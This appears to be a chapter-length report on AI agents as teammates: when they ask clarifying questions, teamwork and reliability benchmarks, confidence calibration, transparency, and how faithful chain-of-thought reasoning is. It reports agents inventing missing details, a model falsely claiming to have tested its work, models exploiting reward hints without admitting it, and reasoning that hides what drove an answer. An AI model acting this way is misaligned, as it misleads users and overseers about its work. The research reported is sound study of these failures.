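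The weakest part of the rule is the 30%, because the agent has to estimate it. An agent that never realizes the request has two readings will in effect put it at zero and go ahead. Dong and colleagues had language models state their own probabilities, and the resulting method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One of their tasks was to predict which of three flights a traveler would choose, given five earlier choices and the option of asking questions. The agent couldn't overlook a possibility in that task because it was given all three flights, but in ordinary work it doesn't get a list of the possibilities.

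### Whether agents ask

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested agents on 300 software and database tasks from which annotators had removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information. One task, for example, required counting "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick." The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, and the colleague supplied a missing piece when asked about it.

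Four leading models of early 2026 solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 67–85% of the software tasks when they were given all the information. When they had to ask for what was missing, they solved 5–39% of the database tasks and 1–9% of the software tasks.

These pass rates slightly understate the agents' judgment, because a single unresolved gap failed the whole task. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each gap would find all of four gaps about 14% of the time. The share of gaps found is a fairer measure, but it was still low, ranging from 14% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 61% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks. On the software tasks, no model exceeded 37%.

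Asking every question at the start would have helped little. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database task descriptions without access to the databases, it found only 11% of the gaps. Most gaps become visible only once the work is under way, when the agent may already have committed to an assumption.

Agents that write research reports have a similar problem. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) first looked at what real users leave out, using two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and such an agent. When these users rewrote a question after seeing the answer, they most often added its scope (such as a time or place), a precise technical term, or a preference about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed such details from existing test questions and gave the less specific versions to three agents.

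The reports met the original need less well, particularly when scope or terminology was missing. Their citations remained as accurate as before, so a user could check every source and still not notice that the report answered a different question. Most of the time, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, these reports lost more quality than those in which the agent showed no sign of noticing a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious, in which case stating an assumption is a poor substitute for asking the user.

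Some models instead ask questions they don't need to. In *LHAW* (2026), a test using long tasks with missing details, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any, while Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. Asking too little is still the more common fault. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a test in which ten models asked too little, a problem that worsened as conversations went on, and another in which agents tended to make up missing details that a tool required.

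Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary agents asked fewer questions when set to reason for longer. The agents seemed to use most of the extra reasoning to compose a better answer and little of it to check whether they had understood the request.

Developers have since replaced several of the models in these tests, so the percentages are a poor guide to the newest agents.

### Teaching agents to ask

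Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models only told to ask when in doubt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. Their training method therefore uses two rewards. One is for asking when the request is ambiguous and answering when it isn't. The other depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the correct answer.

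Trinh and colleagues trained a medium-sized model with a reward that balances the share of gaps it found against the share of its questions that were relevant. If the reward counted only the gaps found, an agent could do well by asking about everything. Under their measure, an agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores 14.5%. The trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks. The improvement carried over between software and database work, which suggests that the model had learned something general about recognizing when it couldn't resolve a doubt alone.

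An agent can also do as well with fewer questions if they are better ones. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask questions about software tasks matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Beyond a certain point, asking more questions often left performance unchanged or made it worse, partly because the answers added irrelevant material to the model's input.

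Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid training. Their program has a language model list several things the user might want and weigh how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's likely answers to a question and estimates how much better the agent would do after hearing them than if it acted at once. They tried it on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than an agent that always asked. In a separate question-answering test where users could correct it afterwards, it was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total.

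These experiments mostly used simulated users, which don't get annoyed and, in the cooking tasks, had a fixed list of preferences. A real passenger might answer "whatever's easiest" and then be unhappy with the result. The experiments are good evidence that developers can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask, but they don't measure how much an interruption burdens a real user, and the rule depends on that number as much as on the 30%.

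### Testing agents as teammates

Asking is only part of being a good partner. In November 2026, Wu, Pappu and colleagues tested a much wider range of behavior in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. Their Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark has 240 tasks, 30 for each of eight dimensions of teamwork taken from research on human teams. They based 94 on real records, such as accident reports and clinical cases, and adapted the rest from existing tests.

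Each model attempts three versions of a task. It first works alone with all the facts, then usually in a team of two to five in which everyone behaves well. In the third version, which is the test itself, a teammate creates a problem, or the model inherits work that a weaker model has corrupted. Only tasks that the model solved alone count toward its score, so that it isn't judged a poor collaborator because it lacks the medical knowledge a task requires. A program checks the final result, for example by comparing the team's answer with the known one.

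Wu and colleagues tested 19 models. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest at default settings, with 76.6 out of 100. Every model passed most tasks when its teammates behaved well, but scored between 20.2 and 46.6 points lower when there was a problem. The averages below are for five frontier models, the flagships of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Dimension | The problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting misconduct | A teammate falsifies or hides a result | 100 |
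| Resisting unsafe pressure | A teammate pushes for a dangerous shortcut | 96 |
| Sharing and seeking information | A teammate has the deciding fact but doesn't see its importance | 88 |
| Keeping the team on track | A senior teammate gets absorbed in a minor problem near a deadline | 83 |
| Taking over | A weaker model has left cheating or false records behind | 81 |
| Taking initiative | Something needs doing and it is nobody's job | 73 |
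| Emotional intelligence | A teammate with a key fact gets upset and withdraws | 45 |
| Handling conflict | A teammate demands a particular split and threatens to leave | 16 |

The near-perfect safety scores probably reflect how much effort developers put into training models to refuse, although some models complied more often when a larger group backed the unsafe request.

Models did better on the conflict tasks than their score there, the lowest of all, suggests. In these tasks, the model has to find the division of resources with the highest combined value for both sides. Frontier models asked about the teammate's needs in 99% of runs, then accepted the teammate's weaker offer in 81%, but the resulting deals were worth 95% of the best possible total on average. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed a split worth 39 points and settled for 37 when the other side threatened to walk out, which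 many people would call reasonable. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring rewards firmness.

Failures of initiative are more worrying for anyone who wants a partner. In one task, a supplier announces that prices will rise 9% on Monday, and a colleague on leave has an £18,640 order planned for that day. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue, found the order and placed it early. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times but protected only its own orders and never opened the queue. In a closer study of six models, 88 of 91 failures occurred because the model didn't notice the need. When models did notice, they nearly always acted. Under pressure or in conflict, by contrast, models usually recognized the problem and then failed to resolve it. Better training in asking questions might help with unnoticed needs, but it would do little for a model that objects to a bad plan and then goes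 along with it.

General capability predicted much of a model's score, but models of nearly equal capability differed by up to 11 points. Setting a model to reason for longer usually helped a little. It improved initiative and emotional intelligence but made models more likely to give in during a conflict.

No people took part as teammates. The difficult teammate follows a script of fixed lines, and language models classify each of the tested agent's messages to decide which line comes next. The other teammates are also language models. The script makes the comparison fair because every tested model faces the same difficult teammate, but it limits what a score of 45 on emotional intelligence can mean. The upset teammate shares the key fact only when the judging models agree that the agent has responded suitably, whereas a real colleague might forgive a clumsy reply or find a flawless one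 irritating. Two people labeled 40 messages and agreed with the judging models on 33, which supports the classification but doesn't show that the script is realistic.

The conversations also last only three to eight rounds, which is long enough to test whether an agent notices a withdrawn colleague, but not whether it builds common ground with someone over months of booking their trips.

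## Predictability and reliability

A traveler who has used the same AI booking agent for months will have some idea of what it does well and when to monitor it closely. Teammates need to be able to predict each other. How well a person can predict an agent depends largely on how it fails, and its average success rate gives little information about that.

Two agents that handle the same ten kinds of booking can both succeed 80% of the time but differ in how predictably they fail. The steady agent always completes eight kinds and always fails the other two, say those that involve vouchers or several airlines. The erratic agent has a one in five chance of failing any booking. A user of the steady agent can learn to handle the two failing kinds personally and leave the rest to the agent, but a user of the erratic agent has to check everything. The erratic agent's one advantage is that a second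 attempt will usually work, provided somebody notices that the first one failed.

Outcome consistency captures this difference. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define it as the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Every task scores 1 for the steady agent, because p is always 1 or 0. For the erratic agent, every task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

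*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes two other common measures, both for repeated attempts at one task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
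| At least one success in five attempts (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Five successes in five attempts (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |

Agents are usually consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model attempted 32 programming scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The share of tasks with inconsistent results also varies between models. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), results changed between repeats on 18% of tasks for one model and 46% for another, although the tasks and conditions were identical.

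Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, found that models can differ far more in consistency than in average success. They had 18 models attempt each of 507 business tasks 20 times, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A program checked the company's records and failed any attempt that had left out a change or made an extra one. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, at 66.5% of attempts, compared with 57.4% for Kimi-K3. It completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times, while Kimi-K3 did so for 17.6%. Many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so a user who read only the closing message could easily have missed the failure.

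### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton took their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where good average performance isn't enough. They use twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1, to measure four dimensions of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. They use "predictability" to mean an agent's ability to tell when it is likely to fail, and "safety" to mean only how often it breaks rules and how much harm this does.

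| Dimension | Metric | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps one must edit to turn one run into another |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and so on |
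| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats change ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Wording | Accuracy on reworded requests ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate, among tasks with similar confidence |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
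| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, among tasks with a violation |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score alone representing predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide a rare disaster. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

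The study tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. It also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and excluded 24 others in which other researchers had found errors. Each model attempted each task five times, with the setting that controls randomness at zero where the model allowed it.

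To make conditions harder, the researchers then had GPT-4o reword every request five times, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also gave each tool call a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout or server error, and renamed fields and changed date formats in the data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

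Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Nearly all models handled tool faults and changed formats well. Many had more trouble with rewording, particularly on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may search for something else. Newer models broke far fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a refund.

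The study's public dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, has a page for each agent. The airline figures below come from *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
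| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Claude 3 Haiku is almost as consistent as GPT-5.5 because it reliably fails. GPT-5.5 scores 0.83 and succeeds about as often as the steady and erratic agents, which score 1 and 0.36. But over only five runs, luck can make an agent look more consistent than it is. The erratic agent would sometimes pass all five, and its score would average about 0.49. GPT-5.5's score is about two-thirds of the way from 0.49 to the steady agent's 1. GPT-5.5 is much less consistent on GAIA, where Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* puts its overall consistency at 0.61, compared with 0.84 on the airline tasks.

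The headline finding that reliability lags behind accuracy partly reflects how the two are scored. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But reliability had much less room to rise, because an agent that fails everything scores 1 for outcome consistency and most of the agents already score above 0.9 for robustness. It is more worrying that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, a finding that doesn't depend on comparing reliability with accuracy.

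The study used only two benchmarks, a narrow sample of what agents do, and ran each with a single scaffold, the program that supplies the model's tools and instructions. Another scaffold might give quite different results. Setting randomness to zero may also make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use, and a language model can misjudge whether a rule was broken. The tracker lists two problems that the researchers fixed before final publication. The original consistency formula gave zero to every task on which the five runs weren't unanimous, and agents could find the GAIA answers in several ways, including on websites that hosted copies.

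In late November 2026, the tracker's newest models were still GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Li and colleagues' business tasks are better evidence for later models, and they still show the gap. Even Claude Opus 5, which led that test, failed more than half of the tasks at least once.

### When an agent can tell that it will fail

An inconsistent agent would be easier to work with if it could warn its user when it was likely to be wrong. This involves both calibration and discrimination, and an agent can have one without the other. An agent that states 80% confidence in every booking and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help the user decide which bookings to check. Another agent might state 99% confidence in every booking it gets right and 95% in every booking it gets wrong. The 95% is far too high, but a user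 who noticed the pattern could catch every mistake by checking the bookings with confidence below 97%.

The steady agent could in principle do perfectly on both counts by reporting zero confidence on the two tasks it always fails. If the erratic agent's failures are pure chance, the most accurate confidence it can report before any booking is 80%. Inconsistency therefore limits how much warning an agent can give, although the agent might still notice an error after it happens.

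Rabanser and colleagues found that agents had become noticeably better calibrated, meaning better at estimating how often they succeed overall. The improvement was especially clear in Claude models, although every agent was still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination, the ability to pick out which tasks they will fail, had generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where it had worsened in some of the newest models.

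The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to distinguish successes from failures, but an agent can score well through calibration alone. GPT-5.5 scores 0.844 on the airline tasks, while an agent with the same accuracy that reported 79.5% confidence every time would score 0.837. If GPT-5.2 had reported its overall accuracy as its confidence on every task, it would have scored 0.76, well above the 0.695 it achieved.

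Other research also finds substantial overconfidence. In Kaddour, Patel and colleagues' *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Halfway through long web searches, agents in *Last Step Matters* (2026) were 77% confident on average, but 31% of the searches succeeded. One explanation, from *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), is that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to instead of criticizing them. More information about the task may help, since agents in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) overrated their results less when they had it.

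It is less clear when a user should ask for an agent's confidence. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than ordinary reviews made afterward, though the difference was not always significant. *Last Step Matters*, by contrast, found that early confidence was a poor guide and improved sharply near the end. The type of work may explain the difference, since a web search can look hopeless until the agent finds the deciding page, while the difficulty of a programming task may be clear from the start. How well confidence predicts success also depends heavily on the model. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models assessed their own performance in physical tasks, and discrimination ranged from 0.53, barely better than guessing, to 0.93.

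### What users expect of an agent

An agent that consistently fails on the same tasks is predictable only if its user can work out the pattern. A user can easily learn that an agent can't handle vouchers. But if the agent always fails on a set of fare codes with nothing obvious in common, the user may be no better off than with an agent that fails erratically.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had people play a game in which they inspected products with advice from an AI system and decided when to accept the advice. Teams did better when a simple rule described the system's errors, and when the system failed every time the rule applied rather than only sometimes. By this standard, an agent that fails at every booking involving a voucher may be a better partner than one that fails at a third of them.

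People have to guess what a language model can do from limited experience with it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected about 19,000 judgments from people who saw how a person or model answered one question and then predicted how they would answer another. People generalized in consistent ways, but the models' abilities didn't follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. Someone who sees a model solve a difficult problem will reasonably expect it to solve an easier one, but that expectation is much more reliable for human colleagues. The models in the study are now old, but users of newer agents face the same problem whenever an agent's strengths differ from a person's.

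An update can also improve an agent while making the user's understanding of it outdated. Suppose the user of the steady agent always handles the two problem bookings personally, so all ten get done. The developer then releases a version that can do both but fails a kind of booking it used to get right, perhaps trips with a child. The agent's success rate rises from 80% to 90%, but the user has no reason to check trips with a child, so the number of correct bookings falls from ten to nine.

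Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this effect in a second paper from 2019, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They proposed measuring an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example, that is seven out of eight, or 87.5%. They also showed that developers can train for compatibility by penalizing new errors more heavily than old ones, though this usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Their systems were simple classifiers, which sort cases into categories. A company that replaces its whole model every few months would find old behavior much harder to preserve, but it could still publish which kinds of task the new model does worse.

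### Reliability as a separate goal

The argument that developers should just make agents more capable has some mathematical support, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. An agent with average success a, at 50% or above, has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.36 at 80% success and 0.96 at 99%, so high consistency is guaranteed only when an agent is extremely accurate.

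Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument for perfect accuracy but consider it irrelevant to agents still far from perfect. In a blog post on the study, *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents acting alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped mattering. They concede that extending the recent trend in a straight line gives perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect slower progress because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

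The skeptic's argument is weakest on discrimination, which is an agent's ability to tell its correct results from its mistakes. An agent that gets 99% of bookings right may still be unable to tell which ones are in the other 1%. Its rare mistakes could also do more damage than frequent ones, because most people will have stopped checking after 80 perfect bookings.

Another objection is that people sometimes want variation. A writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be useless, and an agent that can try several routes to a goal may cope better with obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues respond that users of their metrics can drop or reweight the ones that don't suit a job. That makes sense for the metrics on the mix and order of actions, but outcome consistency is mostly compatible with variety because it records only whether each result was acceptable. For example, a passenger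 who asks for weekend ideas five times may want a different city each time, and the agent's outcomes would still be consistent if every suggestion were within the budget.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its work before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant if a person reviews everything it does. The same agent would be a poor choice for issuing refunds overnight without review.

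### Making agents more predictable

Developers can train a model to report its confidence accurately by penalizing the squared difference between its confidence and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 when the model reports 70% and 0.30 when it reports 100%, so it does best by reporting the true figure. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) added this penalty to the usual reward for correct answers. This improved calibration with no loss of accuracy, whereas training with the usual reward alone had made calibration worse.

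Developers can also correct an agent's confidence after training. If an agent has succeeded in 60% of the tasks to which it gave a 90% chance of success, the program around it can display 60% instead. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* concludes that agents' confidence needs such a correction before anyone reads it as a probability. The correction improves calibration but can't improve discrimination, because the tasks stay in the same order. Changing the question may also help. Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration by telling the agent to look for bugs in the work instead of asking whether it had succeeded.

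A model's internal states may contain more information than its reports. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared methods that use these states with methods that use only the model's output. The internal methods predicted success best in all nine combinations of model and task environment. But most users can't apply them, because companies that sell access to leading models don't expose the internal states.

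Repeated testing shows which kind of unreliability an agent has. Milletarì and Kundu separate two sources of error in a measured success rate:

variance of the measured rate = (B + W/N) / M

M is the number of tasks and N is the number of runs per task. B is the variance in success rates between tasks, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. If a tester picks ten bookings at random and runs each once, the measured success rate will typically be off by about 13 percentage points for both the steady and the erratic agent. Running each booking five times reduces the error to about 6 points for the erratic agent. It doesn't reduce the error for the steady agent, whose result depends on how many voucher bookings are in the sample, so the tester needs to sample more bookings for that agent.

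Small differences between agents take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of a 500-task programming benchmark, which found that detecting a 2-point improvement took about nine runs of the whole benchmark and a 1-point improvement about 36. Showing that failures are rare is even harder. The erratic agent has a 33% chance of passing any given task five times in a row, so five passes prove little. Being 95% confident that an agent fails a task less than 1% of the time requires about 300 runs without a failure. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin and keeping the metrics separate, so that a good score on one can't hide a bad score on another.

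An agent can also abstain by declining a task or passing it to a person when its confidence is low. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a justified abstention should count as a success. Whether abstaining works depends on discrimination. If the steady agent declined the two tasks it always fails, it would get everything else right, but the erratic agent would gain nothing by declining tasks in advance. In the Princeton study, most models could modestly raise their accuracy on GAIA by skipping the tasks they were least confident about. On τ-bench, most would have done about as well by skipping tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. Abstaining based on stated confidence is therefore not yet a dependable safeguard.

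Narrowing the task requires less of the agent, because a person decides in advance what it may attempt. Persistent failures are the easiest to exclude. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analytical work in several stages, 11 of 13 agents failed at least one of three attempts on every task of one type. A company could assign tasks of that type to its staff instead. Narrower settings may also help with the remaining tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording requests did less damage on τ-bench because an airline request leads to only a few valid sequences of actions, however the customer phrases it. Explicit rules can narrow an agent's options further.

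A claim that an agent is reliable should go no further than the evidence. Pan and colleagues hold that such a claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the system's intended operating conditions, and test results from those conditions. "This agent is 95% reliable" includes none of these. "In 300 trials on single-airline tickets without vouchers, it never booked the wrong flight or exceeded the limit" comes much closer. Even that claim may no longer hold after the developer changes the model, the instructions or a tool, so someone has to repeat the affected tests after each update.

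## Transparency and explanation

A confidence score can help a user decide which of an agent's results to check, but the user also needs information to check them with. Researchers usually discuss this need as "transparency", a word they use loosely. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 32 papers on robots and virtual characters and found "transparency", "explainability", "expressivity" and "predictability" used for much the same thing. Calling an agent transparent may mean that people can see its actions and plan, that it gives reasons for its decisions, that those reasons actually produced the decisions, or that people know its limits and who built it. An agent can have some of these properties without the others.

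Suppose the agent is about to buy the passenger a $385 seat on the 9:40 flight. The passenger can see what it has done and what it plans to do if the screen lists the sites it has searched, the flight it has selected and the payment it is about to make. The program that runs the agent can produce this list reliably, because all the agent's commands pass through that program. The agent's own summary is less reliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on tests of the model Claude Mythos 5, describes a case in which the model claimed to have tested its work from end to end when it hadn't. But even with a perfect record of the agent's clicks, the passenger wouldn't know why it picked the 9:40 flight.

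An agent that books flights might say it chose the 9:40 because that flight arrives earliest. The passenger can confirm the arrival time, but the agent may have chosen the flight only because it was at the top of the search results. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, call such an argument a justification. It supports the decision but need not reflect how the system reached it. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the logic that produced the decision. One way to test this is to reorder the search results and run the agent again. If it picks the new top flight and gives a different reason, arrival time probably didn't determine its first choice.

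The passenger could know all this and still not know that the agent misreads fare rules that airlines publish as images, or that its maker collects a fee from some airlines. A notice on the sign-up page could disclose both problems in general terms, but a passenger who had read only the notice would not know whether either one affects the 9:40 flight.

### What an agent should show

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model of what an agent's display should contain. They started from the psychological concept of situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Their model has three corresponding levels:

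| Level | What the agent shows | In the rebooking case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | "Buying the 9:40 for $385" |
| 2 | Its reasoning, including the constraints it considered | "It's the only flight under $400 that lands before your noon meeting" |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts, with the chance of success and any uncertainty | "You should land at 11:20, but there's a one in five chance of missing the connection" |

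An agent doesn't always need to show all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that a person in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome. The reasoning is most useful when the person knows something the agent doesn't. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of experiments on the model, gives the example of a planner that considers an unimportant constraint. The human operator can tell the planner to ignore the constraint only if it shows that the constraint affected the plan. Similarly, if the client has just moved the meeting to three o'clock, the passenger will see from the agent's reasoning, the second level, that it is solving the wrong problem.

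Transparency should sometimes reduce trust. Lee and See argue that people's trust in a system should match its capability, and Chen and colleagues expect people to trust an unreliable agent less once they can see how it works.

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested the second level. Sixty people aged 18 to 32 each guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through three half-hour missions. An agent suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Participants could spot the wrong ones using messages from a commander, but they also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions. One group of 20 saw only the agent's suggestions. Another also saw a brief reason, such as dense fog ahead. The third saw the reason and the age of the information behind it, such as one hour.

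| What the agent showed | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Trust in the agent (scale of 12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |

A few words of explanation cut the number of wrong suggestions people accepted by about two-thirds. Differences in how often they rejected good advice were small enough to be due to chance. The group that saw only the reason also reported the least trust, which is sensible when an agent is wrong a third of the time. The reason probably helped by giving people something specific to compare with the commander's messages.

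Adding the age of the information undid most of the improvement. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because it isn't obvious what to conclude from an hour-old report of fog. In a second experiment, participants could see information about both the original route and the suggested one. The agent's reasons then had little effect, perhaps because participants could already judge the suggestion for themselves.

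The evidence on showing uncertainty is mixed. According to the 2018 review, people supervising a planning agent for several unmanned vehicles made the best decisions when it showed all three levels, including uncertainty. Showing uncertainty helped again in a follow-up, but people took longer to decide. With a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad, showing predictions improved people's understanding, but showing uncertainty as well brought no further benefit.

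Researchers designed the explanations in these experiments, so they could make sure each one fit its suggestion. But an agent built on a language model writes its own explanations.

### How a language model's written reasoning can mislead

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces this text in the same way as any other, one word or word fragment at a time, with each becoming part of the input for the next. Developers commonly train such models by giving them problems and rewarding correct final answers. This makes reasoning that tends to lead to correct answers more common, whether or not it is a complete record of what influenced the model.

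A language model's written reasoning affects its answer. When choosing a flight, a model that writes down each arrival time can use those times in later steps. But its whole input also remains available at every step, so a "recommended" label beside one flight can influence the choice without appearing in the reasoning. Unlike a program that applies written rules, a language model contains no list of rules that it could print to explain its choice.

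*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) measured how often a model's reasoning leaves out something that changed its answer. Models answered multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The hints included an expert's supposed opinion and an answer hidden in the data attached to the question. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail don't show that an explanation is complete.

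The same researchers also trained models on problems where following a hint to a wrong answer earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the hints almost every time, but in most of these experiments they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download. It used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and produced 10,276 cases in which a text hint changed the model's answer. The models acknowledged the hint's influence in 70% of these cases overall, ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was almost no guide to how faithful its reasoning was. The kind of hint mattered more, and so did the way of counting:

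| The hint | Acknowledged, according to a single AI judge | Acknowledged, according to a phrase search backed by three AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 36% | 69% |
| A professor believes this answer | 54% | 97% |
| The question's data include an answer key | 70% | 60% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79% | 88% |

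The two methods' results differ most for the hint that gives a professor's opinion. The phrase search counted any mention of the opinion as an acknowledgment and left only the remaining cases to the three judges. The single judge had to decide in every case whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model might note the professor's opinion, set out to solve the problem independently and then arrive at the professor's answer. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgment, even though the reasoning contains no statement that the opinion affected the answer.

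Under both methods, models fairly often acknowledged using an answer that someone had obtained improperly. By the single judge's count, they acknowledged much less often that they were repeating an answer they had supposedly given before. A personal agent with a memory may behave similarly. If its notes show that it booked a certain airline last time, it may book the same one again and give the user some other reason.

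DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 39% to 75% between the two studies, but this isn't good evidence of progress. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model itself may have changed in between. The newer scores may also understate how faithful the models' reasoning is. Some of the changed answers might have changed without any hint, and a model can't acknowledge an influence that didn't exist.

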